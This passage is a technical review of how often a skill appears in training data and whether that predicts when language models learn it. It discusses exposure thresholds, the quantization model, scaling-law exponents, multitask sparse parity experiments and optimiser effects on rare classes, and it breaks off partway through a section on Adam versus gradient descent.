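# Frequency of a skill in training data as a predictor of when it is learned

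## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network trained on text meets some words, facts and skills far more often than others, and researchers widely believe that it learns the common ones first. A stronger claim is that frequency determines what a network learns first, when it learns it, and whether it learns it at all. If that were true, researchers could predict much of what a model will be able to do at a given point in training by counting how often words, facts and skills appear in the data beforehand.

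Here, "skill" means anything a model can be tested on, such as a word, a fact, a grammatical rule, or a task like adding two numbers. "Frequency" means how common something is in the training data. It is unrelated to the wave frequencies of "spectral bias", the tendency of neural networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

### How a language model learns from text

Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, which is high when the model gave the right token a low probability:

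loss = −log₂ P(correct token)

Researchers measure this loss in bits and also call it surprisal. A model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits. One that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss slightly, and moves on to more text.

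Each such change is a training step, and it draws on a large batch of passages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The version with 7 billion parameters processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens at every step, or about 4.2 million tokens. Its main training phase covers 3.90 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 930,000 steps. The 13-billion-parameter version uses batches twice as large, so by step 1,000 it has processed about 8 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for the smaller model. The number of tokens processed is therefore a better measure than the number of steps for comparing models.

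Developers also save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, which let researchers test what the model could do at each point. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small models, saved 222 checkpoints of each, and used the checkpoints to continue various pieces of text. At step zero the output was random words. After 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps the models repeated phrases like "of the first", and by 10,000 steps they could generally finish a sentence sensibly. So almost the first thing these models learned was which tokens are common, which makes it somewhat harder to tell when they learned a particular word.

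### Unequal frequencies

Word frequencies in a long text follow an approximate power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Rank the words from most to least common, and the frequency f of the word at rank R is roughly

f(R) ∝ R^(−α), with α close to 1

The second most common word then appears half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this gives a straight line. This kind of distribution, with a few very common items and many rare ones, is called Zipfian after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. The fit is imperfect. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes a second, steeper slope among very rare words, with an exponent above two. The simple law is therefore least reliable for rare items, where it would be most useful because a model is most likely to miss them altogether.

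Names, like words, vary widely in frequency. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that China appears 441 million times in the OLMo 2 training corpus and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, a ratio of about 65 to 1 between two fairly well-known countries. The most mentioned country in the corpus is mentioned about 8,600 times as often as the least mentioned.

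### Frequency, exposure count and use frequency

Frequency is a share of the data. What a model has actually had to learn from at a given moment is the exposure count, the number of times it has met the skill so far:

exposure count = frequency × tokens seen

This holds when the data are well mixed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes that the OLMo 2 developers shuffled their corpus at random before training, so exposures build up steadily. After 1% of the corpus, a model has seen about 4.4 million mentions of China and about 68,000 of Luxembourg. It reaches 4.4 million mentions of Luxembourg only after about 65% of the corpus.

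A skill's frequency and the number of times a model has been exposed to it can change separately. OLMo 2 models train on a different data mixture for the last 5 to 10% of their training computation. Walsh and colleagues explain that the developers raised the share of high-quality web text in this mixture and added synthetic mathematics. A skill's frequency jumps at that point, so an average over the whole run would give the wrong exposure count at nearly every checkpoint. Repeating a dataset also adds exposures without changing any frequency, as happened when the models of Chang and colleagues went through 5.1 billion tokens more than six times. It is safer to count exposures cumulatively up to each checkpoint, as Chan and colleagues did.

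A skill can be useful in text that never names it, so searching for its name can undercount how often it is useful. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses use frequency, the chance that a skill helps with a randomly chosen prediction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the word "plural" appears 20 times in every million tokens, while the rule for forming English plurals helps with one prediction in a hundred. Over a billion tokens, the word appears 20,000 times and the rule is useful 10 million times, so a forecast that used the word count would underestimate the rule's use frequency by a factor of 500. Searching for names can also overestimate how often a skill is useful. Country names are common in web text, but sentences from which a model could learn to compare the areas of two countries are scarce.

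The distinction hardly matters for a single word, since the model has to predict the word every time it appears. It matters a great deal for a grammatical rule or a reasoning task, and use frequency is then much harder to measure because one has to know which predictions the skill helps with.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a model learns a skill once it has met it some definite number of times. That number is the exposure threshold, written τ. If f is the skill's frequency, then

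learning time in tokens = τ / f

If a skill appears once in every million tokens and a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn it, the model would learn it after a billion tokens. Real learning may not work this way, but this calculation shows how much we have to assume to make each version of the frequency claim.

The weakest version of the claim is that frequency predicts acquisition order, the ranking of skills by learning time. This can hold even if τ differs between skills, as long as τ varies less than frequency does. For example, a model would learn facts about Luxembourg before facts about China only if the facts about China needed more than 65 times as many exposures. A few reversals between skills of similar frequency would therefore be weak evidence against the claim. Stronger evidence would be a rare skill that models regularly learn before much more common ones, or a weak correlation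 between the rankings by frequency and by learning time.

A bolder claim is that frequency predicts the learning time itself. That requires an actual value for τ, and one that carries over from the skills used to estimate it to new ones. Two equally frequent skills that the same model learns at very different times would count against it. So would one skill that two models learn at very different times from the same data, unless the forecaster can say in advance how τ depends on the model. This claim can fail while the claim about order survives. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested 91 simple tasks on checkpoints from four families of models and found broadly the same order in all of them, although the absolute times varied. (Agreement between models does not show that frequency set the order. A shared ranking of difficulty would have the same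 effect.)

Researchers often measure learning time on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where an error of 0.3 looks small but means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that error can amount to a long stretch of training.

The remaining claim is that frequency predicts whether a model learns a skill at all. If there is a threshold, a model fails to learn any skill it encounters fewer than τ times before training ends. With 3.90 trillion tokens and a threshold of 1,000, the cut-off would be one appearance in 3.9 billion tokens. It would count against the claim if a model learned a skill from far fewer exposures than other skills seem to need, because it generalised from related ones, or if it failed to learn a skill that appears often in its data. The second seems to have happened with OLMo 2. Chan and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter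 model learned to compare the areas of countries after about a trillion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter model had still not learned to do so after nearly four trillion from the same corpus. Letting τ depend on model size would make the claim fit this result, but then frequency alone would no longer predict whether a model learns a skill.

All three are claims about prediction. It is harder to establish from ordinary text whether frequency is also the cause, because common things differ from rare things in other ways. In the training text used in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021), for example, more frequent words also tended to be shorter and less concrete. Statistical controls help up to a point, but a cleaner method is to change how often something appears and leave the rest of the data the same.

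### When a skill counts as learned

Checking any of these claims requires a test for whether a skill has been "learned". A model's overall loss is not enough, because it falls smoothly even as individual skills are gained and lost. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss by example and by direction of change in the network's parameters, and finds groups of examples that improve together at particular moments, though these improvements barely show in the total loss. Researchers therefore have to test skills one at a time, which they can do in several ways.

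One is a fixed accuracy mark: the learning time is the first checkpoint at which the model answers, say, 50% of test questions correctly. Another is relative, and takes the first checkpoint at which the model reaches some share of its own best score on the task. A third looks at loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fit an S-shaped curve to the loss on a single token in its context:

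loss(t) ≈ L + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − t₀))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here L is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, λ sets how abrupt it is, and t₀, the middle of the drop, is the learning time.

These tests can disagree badly about the same skill. Take an imaginary model that is learning the capitals of countries:

| Tokens seen | Loss on the answer (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
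| 10 billion | 11.0 | 0% |
| 20 billion | 10.0 | 2% |
| 40 billion | 5.0 | 12% |
| 80 billion | 3.5 | 35% |
| 160 billion | 2.8 | 52% |
| 320 billion | 2.5 | 60% |

Loss completes half of its drop between 20 and 40 billion tokens, when the model still gets most of the answers wrong. The model reaches half of its best score, 30%, by the 80-billion-token checkpoint. With a fixed threshold of 50%, τ is 160 billion tokens, and with a threshold of 80%, the model never counts as having learned the skill. All of these tests are valid, but they measure different things, so a value of τ from one can't be used for another.

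The choice of mark affects the order in which skills count as learned, as well as the dates. When Liu and colleagues compared acquisition orders between pairs of models, the average rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.86 with a fixed mark of 50% accuracy, and 0.79 with a mark of 80% that the model had to hold for three checkpoints in a row. With marks set relative to each model's own best score, it fell to 0.53 and 0.50. They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of their own best score early without being any good at the task. That seems right but incomplete. They also put all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its ranking, so some of the agreement under fixed marks may reflect whether models learn a task at all, rather than when they learn it.

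Tests based on loss can build in some of the link between frequency and learning time. Chang and Bergen adapted their definition from research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children produce it. They count a word as learned when the model's surprisal is halfway between random guessing and the lowest value the model ever reaches for that word. If guessing gives 15.6 bits and the lowest value is 3.6, the cut-off is 9.6 bits. Consider a model that ignores context and predicts every word by its overall frequency. A word that makes up one per cent of the text has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits for this model, so it passes the test before the model has learned anything about how the word is used. A word that appears once in a million tokens has a surprisal of about 20 bits, which is worse than guessing, and cannot pass until the model uses context.

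Models do pass through such a stage. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that a word's learning curve tends to plateau, at a height matching the surprisal expected from the word's frequency alone. The paper fits two S-shaped curves per word instead of one. A word whose surprisal drops twice has two possible learning times, and the later one is closer to what most people would mean by knowing the word.

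Models also forget. Chang and colleagues found tokens whose surprisal fell and then rose again over long stretches of training, so a model that passes a test may later fail it. Requiring the model to pass at several checkpoints in a row guards against flukes but makes the recorded date of learning later.

Finally, a learning time is only as precise as the gap between checkpoints. Chang and colleagues saved checkpoints 100 steps apart at the start of training and 25,000 steps apart at the end. The first public OLMo 2 checkpoints come after the models have trained on several billion tokens. All skills learned before then get the same learning time, and very common skills are the most likely to be among them.

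## Theory: how skill frequencies could set an order and a schedule

As a language model trains on more text, its average loss falls along a curve close to a power law. Several theories explain this curve by proposing that the network learns a very large number of separate skills, roughly from the most common to the rarest. In these theories, each new skill lowers the loss by a small step, and there are so many steps that their sum looks smooth.

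### A learner that only memorises

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) presents the simplest version. The data consist of separate features, such as words, each with one correct label. The learner stores every feature it sees with its label, so it answers correctly for any feature it has seen before and fails on any new one. The exposure threshold τ is therefore 1.

If feature i has frequency θᵢ, the chance that the learner has still not met it after n examples is (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ. The expected error on the next example is therefore

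Eₙ = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Features much more common than one in n add almost nothing to this sum, because the learner has almost certainly met them. The error comes mostly from features with a frequency of around 1/n or less. As n grows, this frontier moves down the ranking, and how fast the error falls depends on how much of the data lies beyond it. For a Zipfian distribution, with θᵢ ∝ i^−(α+1), Hutter obtains

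Eₙ ∝ n^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 1, the error falls as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With α = 0.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much.

Here α is the amount by which the Zipf exponent exceeds 1. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, so α is close to zero and the formula breaks down. If frequencies were proportional to 1/rank over an endless list of words, they would add up to more than 100%, so the law can hold only up to some finite rank. Hutter tested the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words appear only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster than the power law, as expected with a finite vocabulary.

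Other distributions give different curves. With m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Many distributions lead to some kind of power law, but mostly with an exponent of 1, well above the exponents researchers measure in language models. Within this model, only something like a Zipfian distribution makes the error fall that slowly.

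Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but thinks the true reason for the power laws can probably be found in it. The model's biggest omission is generalisation. Its learner gets no help with a new word from the thousands it already knows, whereas a neural network often does.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues kept the basic idea but replaced memorised features with skills, which they call quanta. Their hypothesis has three parts:

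- Prediction breaks down into separate quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network, or one with more data, simply gets further down the same list.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

If k is a quantum's place in the list, its use frequency is

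pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that every prediction depends on at most one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues call the monogenic case, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

Lₙ = a + (b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

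The part of the loss above the floor a is the total frequency of the skills the network has not yet learned, and it falls as n^(−α).

The derivation assumes the order of learning and does not explain it. It also equates usefulness with frequency, which is correct only if every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is used. Michaud and colleagues check what happens when the reductions differ. Suppose that, before learning a quantum, the network can only guess the right token from its overall frequency. A quantum used once in a million predictions then reduces the loss by about 20 bits per use, and one used once in a thousand reduces it by about 10. The rarer quantum helps twice as much per use but is used a thousand times less often, so the order barely changes. The loss still follows a power law, apart from a logarithmic correction that matters less as n grows. The theory's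 prediction therefore depends little on whether the reductions are equal, but this also means that a good power-law fit is only weak evidence about which assumptions are correct.

Dependence between skills is a bigger problem. The model treats quanta as independent, but Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some quanta build on others, may be more realistic. A network would then learn a common skill late if that skill relied on a rare one, and an order based only on frequency of use would place the common skill too early.

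### Three limits on the number of quanta

Nobody can observe n directly, so Michaud and colleagues derive how it relates to each of three things researchers control: model size, the amount of data and the number of training steps.

**Model size.** If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c, a network with N parameters has room for about N/c quanta, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). The exponent for model size, α_N, is therefore α.

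This may explain why only the larger of the two OLMo 2 models learned to compare the areas of countries. The smaller one may have run out of capacity. Taken strictly, though, this explanation implies that the smaller model should also have failed to learn every skill with a lower use frequency.

**Data.** Now suppose that the network has plenty of room but a limited dataset, which it goes through repeatedly. It learns a quantum only if the dataset contains at least τ examples that use it. Among D examples, about D · pₖ use quantum k, so the last quantum it learns is the one for which

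D · pₙ = τ

Since pₙ is proportional to n^−(α+1), the number of quanta grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Putting this into the formula for the loss gives an exponent for data of

α_D = α / (α + 1)

**Training steps.** Large language models mostly see new text at each step, and Michaud and colleagues argue that the speed of optimisation may then limit what they learn. A quantum that helps with few predictions has little effect on the average gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the parameters. If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ, and the first takes T steps, then the n-th takes T · n^(α+1) steps. After S steps the network has learned (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, which gives the same exponent as for data. The 1/pₖ relationship is a plausible guess about how gradients work, but learning times in the paper's own artificial task did not quite follow it.

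For a numerical example, take α = 0.5 and τ = 1,000. Then ζ(1.5) is about 2.61, and the schedule is as follows:

| Place in the ranking | Use frequency | Examples needed | Share of avoidable loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.6 | 2,600 | 62% |
| 10 | 1 in 83 | 83,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 2.6 million | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 83 million | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 2.6 billion | 0.8% |

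Learning the 10,000th skill takes 1,000 times as much data as learning the 100th, because it is 100 times further down the ranking and 100^1.5 is 1,000. Over that range, the loss that the network could still avoid falls only tenfold. In this model, ten times as many parameters make room for ten times as many skills, but ten times as much data is enough to learn only about 4.6 times as many.

Doubling τ would double every entry in the third column and leave the order unchanged. Thresholds that differ between skills could change the order, though, and there is reason to expect such differences. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with one that has to work out the rules of an artificial grammar. The grammar expands each label into a string of symbols, then expands each of those symbols, and so on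 for L levels. A network can infer the rules only once it has seen enough examples for the correlations between symbols to stand out from chance. Its learning curve is S-shaped, with a midpoint that scales as

P* = v · m^L

where v is the number of different symbols and m the number of ways to expand each one. If every symbol has ten possible expansions, one more level of grammar multiplies the data needed by ten. Two equally common tasks could therefore have very different thresholds because one has a deeper structure, and no count of exposures would reveal it.

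### How much chance disturbs the order

Even if all skills have the same threshold, a network may by chance reach the threshold for a rare skill before it does for a common one. If exposures arrive at random, τ exposures take τ/p examples on average, with a standard deviation of √τ/p. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√τ of the mean, which is 100% for a threshold of 1 and about 3% for a threshold of 1,000.

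If one skill is twice as common as another, the rarer skill is learned first one time in three in Hutter's model, where a single exposure is enough. If learning a skill takes 10 exposures, this happens about 6% of the time, and if it takes 100, less than once in a million. The order is harder to predict when the frequencies are close. If one skill is only 10% more common than the other, the rarer one is still learned first about a quarter of the time when 100 exposures are needed.

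Michaud's essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (2026) includes a simulation in which the order of learning follows skill frequency more closely when the threshold τ is well above 1. Michaud and colleagues point out that a high threshold also makes the loss curve less noisy than in Hutter's model.

If skills take hundreds of examples to learn, luck can't explain why a real model learned a rare skill before one that was twice as common. Either the skills differ in some other way or the frequencies are wrong.

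### Predicted and measured exponents

The model makes a prediction that doesn't require anyone to identify a single quantum. Since α_N = α and α_D = α/(α + 1), the two exponents should satisfy

α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N)

This also means that α_D should always be smaller than α_N.

The best-known measurements come from the developers of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

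L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

where E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the dataset become. They reported exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. The quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is fairly close.

The agreement disappeared when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in a published figure and refitted the formula. They got exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early because the developers averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result small enough to trigger the algorithm's stopping rule. One of the developers later confirmed this. Given an exponent of 0.35 for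 model size, the quantization model predicts 0.26 for data, more than four standard errors below the measured value.

Dropping the assumption of equal thresholds could reconcile the relation with the refit. If the data needed to learn a skill grew as p^(−0.7) instead of p^(−1), the predicted exponent would match. Rare skills would then need fewer exposures than common ones, perhaps because a network that has already learned a lot can build on it. But the value 0.7 is chosen to fit the result, and the Chinchilla runs provide no separate evidence for it.

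More recent runs give another chance to test the relation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed two large sets of training runs: Farseer, with 404 combinations of model size and data, and their own SK-Grid, with 134. They found that the Chinchilla formula goes wrong when a model is very large for its dataset or very small for it, and they proposed a version that lets model size and data interact:

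L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On these two sets of runs, the best fit has k between 0.31 and 0.45. In most tests on larger models or more data, this fit cuts the prediction error by more than half. When data is unlimited, the loss above E falls as N^(−ka), so the exponents to compare with the theory are k·a and k·b.

| Runs and formula | Measured α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
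|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Farseer, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Farseer, interacting formula | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| SK-Grid, interacting formula | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The measured data exponent is above the prediction in every row. The gap is small in the last row but several times as large in the row above it, which describes the same training runs. For Farseer, changing the formula halves α_N. Videau and colleagues also warn that k and E can compensate for each other in the fit, because none of their runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off. With exponents this uncertain, a near match or a near miss is only weak evidence about the prediction.

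The interaction itself is somewhat more consistent with the quantization model. In that model, the number of quanta learned depends on whether network capacity or training examples run out first, so the loss is set by the larger of the two terms, not their sum. The interacting formula approaches this behaviour as k shrinks towards zero while k·a and k·b stay fixed. The fitted values of k lie between this sharp bottleneck and simple addition. On the original Chinchilla runs and on a set of models trained on code, however, k is between 0.77 and 0.90, which is much closer to addition.

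Whether a fit includes the irreducible loss matters even more. Michaud and colleagues measured an α_N of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, by fitting a power law that falls to zero. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the same losses with a constant for the irreducible loss, which nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. They also fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, which suggests there may be no single α_D for the theory to predict.

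### Power-law loss without power-law data

All of this assumes that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. Two papers from early 2026 show that the loss can follow a power law for other reasons.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the power law to how language models compute probabilities. A model gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. In most contexts only a few tokens are likely, so the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, and the model must learn scores that are far apart to match them.

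Suppose that a model already ranks the tokens correctly and only needs to become more confident. Let β be the spread of its scores. Once β is large, though still well short of its target, the remaining loss comes mainly from close calls, where the top two scores are nearly equal. The share of close calls shrinks in proportion to 1/β, and so does the loss:

L ∝ 1/β

The gradient with respect to β is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/β². Training changes β at a rate proportional to the gradient, so

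dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², which gives β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. As the model becomes more confident, the push towards further confidence weakens. The derivation does not include separate skills or how often each one appears.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a one-layer network that learns to imitate another network on random inputs. The loss fell almost exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly flat, and followed a power law with an exponent close to one third when they were peaked. The exponent stayed the same when they gave the inputs a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. They then fitted the loss of the Pythia models at successive checkpoints and found exponents close to one third for every model size, after an early phase that the theory does not cover.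 OLMo models gave similar results.

One weak point is that each fit to a language model includes a free constant for the loss that more training would not remove, and the estimated exponent is sensitive to that constant. Another is that in Pythia, the spread of the scores stops growing partway through training, while the loss keeps falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall to changes in the direction of the parameters, but have only a heuristic argument that this should give the same exponent.

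Still, the result makes the exponent a poor way to tell the theories apart. With α = 0.5, as in the numerical example above, the quantization model also predicts a data exponent of one third (0.5/1.5).

Barkeshli and colleagues removed the power law from the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to one of its neighbours, each chosen with equal probability. All points appeared about equally often. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next point.

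The loss still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. An exponential curve fitted the data scaling much worse, with about 24 times the mean squared error. Counting how often each move occurs would eventually do better than the transformers, because the excess loss of that method falls as 1/D. Hutter also arrives at 1/n for a finite set of features with noisy labels, the case closest to random moves. So the transformers' slow progress on this task seems to come from how they learn, not from a long tail of rare items. Barkeshli and colleagues got much the same results with a network in which a few points have very many links, which does put a power law into the data.

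The structure of the data clearly affects the exponent for model size, however. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on a series of increasingly realistic texts, some of them generated by small language models. The exponent fell from 0.98 on the simplest text, in which each token depends only on the one before, to 0.50 on the output of a two-layer language model. Given that change, the quantization model predicts that the data exponent should have dropped from 0.49 to 0.33, but it fell only from 0.55 to 0.46. These measured values are also hard to reconcile with a universal exponent of one third, although the comparison is loose because Barkeshli and colleagues compared the final losses of separate training runs, while Liu and colleagues followed the loss within a single run.

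A power-law loss curve is therefore weak evidence that networks learn skills in order of frequency. Learning in that order would produce such a curve, but so would softmax alone or transformers learning from data in which everything is about equally common.

Differences in difficulty could also produce a power-law loss curve. A million skills could all appear equally often but need different numbers of exposures. If the share of skills that need more than x exposures falls as x^(−1/3), the loss would fall with the amount of data at the same rate as in the numerical example, where skills differed only in frequency. The two loss curves would have the same shape, even though frequency completely determines the order of learning in the numerical example and has no effect on it here.

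## Artificial tasks: learning order when the frequencies are known

Researchers can isolate the effect of frequency by training networks on artificial data. They define the skills, make them equally difficult, choose how often each one appears, and record when a network learns each one.

### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues built the best-known task of this kind to test the quantization model. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In sparse parity, the network receives a long string of bits, but the answer is the parity of only a few of them, always in the same positions. The network has to learn from examples which positions count.

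The multitask version has many subtasks, each with its own positions. Control bits at the start of the input show which subtask applies. Here is a small version with three subtasks and eight task bits, in which the network sees only the first two columns and has to produce the last:

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 and 7 | 0 |
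| 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 and 7 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 and 5 | 1 |

In the first row the second control bit is on, so the second subtask applies. Positions 2 and 7 both hold a one, so the number of ones is even and the answer is 0. Changing position 7 to a zero changes the answer to 1. The third row has the same task bits as the first but a different answer, because it belongs to another subtask.

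A network that has found only one of the two positions still can't do better than chance, since the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss on each subtask therefore stays at about one bit, the loss from guessing, and then drops quickly. This makes the task suit a theory in which a network either has a skill or lacks it.

The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each depending on three of 100 task bits. The frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the kth most common subtask appeared in proportion to k^(−1.4). The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer for 200,000 steps, using 20,000 new examples at each step. They counted a subtask as learned once the loss on it fell below 0.1 bits.

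The model learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, taking about 1,000 steps for the most common and about 100,000 for rare ones. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. Because the subtasks had the same form and differed systematically only in frequency, these results are good evidence that frequency caused the order.

Learning times scaled approximately as p^(−0.81), where p is the frequency, rather than as the 1/p that the theory predicts. At this rate, a subtask 100 times rarer than another takes about 42 times as long to learn, so the network learns it from only about 42% as many exposures. The threshold τ was lower for rarer skills even when the skills were equally difficult.

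The average loss also fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 for training steps instead of 0.29. The shorter learning times explain only part of this, because putting p^(−0.81) into the theory raises the predicted exponent to just 0.35. Much of the rest may come from the finite list of subtasks, which would steepen the curve as the finite vocabulary did in Hutter's test.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, ran a similar test with 64 subtasks that each depended on two positions. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the subtasks exactly in order of frequency. The network therefore learned some subtasks out of order, probably ones of similar frequency, even though all were equally difficult. Its random initial weights may decide the order in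 such cases. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these weights affect which subtasks a network learns, which would explain why their results for different network sizes were noisier than those for different amounts of data.

### A formula for the learning time

The 1/p rule is more than a guess for one simplified learner. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a model that already contains the right function for every subtask and only has to increase its strength. The strength of skill k, written Rₖ, is the product of two parameters that both start small. Gradient descent changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the other, so progress is slow at first, speeds up as both grow, and levels off near the target strength S:

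Rₖ(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/Rₖ(0) − 1) · e^(−2η pₖ S t))

Here η is the learning rate and t is training time. Setting the left side to one half gives the time at which the skill is half learned:

t = ln(S/Rₖ(0) − 1) / (2η S pₖ)

If all skills start at the same strength, their learning curves have the same shape, stretched in time in proportion to 1/pₖ. Differences in starting strength matter much less because learning time depends on starting strength only logarithmically. A skill that starts at 0.1% of its target takes only about 50% longer to learn than one that starts at 1%.

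A real network also has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by slowing the model by a constant factor of 22, fitted to a network learning only one skill. With the same factor, the model predicted fairly well when a two-layer network would start to learn each of five skills. They also trained a transformer on five skills with α = 0.9 and recorded when each reached 5% of its full strength. The time for the kth skill was proportional to k^1.9, as the formula predicts, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long to appear as the first.

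The formula was less accurate at predicting when the network would finish learning a skill. Several hidden neurons contribute to each skill and they learn at different speeds, so the two-layer network took longer than the model to reach full strength on a skill. Five skills with widely spaced frequencies are also an easy case. When Nam and colleagues gave a network too few hidden neurons for all five, it occasionally learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one, perhaps again because of its initial weights.

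They also measured a threshold directly, by training on datasets of limited size. The network learned a skill once the dataset contained about 800 examples of it. In the 2023 experiment, the network met the most common subtask about 7 million times before solving it (1,000 steps with some 6,900 examples each). The difference is partly due to the size of the tasks, but probably more to examples arriving much faster than the network could use them in the 2023 experiment. If so, the number of steps limited learning there, and most of the exposures were redundant. An exposure threshold measured in one of these situations would be useless for a forecast in the other.

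### Rare items under gradient descent and Adam

Nam and colleagues trained the two-layer network for their timing experiment with plain gradient descent, while Michaud and colleagues used Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal for rare items.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain it with a simple example. Suppose that the network has to learn many classes, such as the possible next tokens, and that each class has a parameter of its own. Gradient descent changes a parameter in proportion to the gradient of the average loss. A class that makes up a share π of the data contributes only that share to the average, so with steps of size a, the fraction of its error that remains after t steps is

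(1 − aπ)^t

Removing most of the error takes on the order of 1/(aπ) steps. A larger step size would speed up learning of the rare classes but make training unstable for the common ones.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and changes every parameter by the same amount. The factor π therefore doesn't affect the size of the update, and all classes improve at the same speed. Adam has a similar effect because it divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients.

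For a simple classification problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved how the loss on a class falls over time:

- gradient descent: loss ∝ 1/(πt)
- sign descent: loss ∝ e^(−ct), with a constant c that does not depend on the frequency of the class

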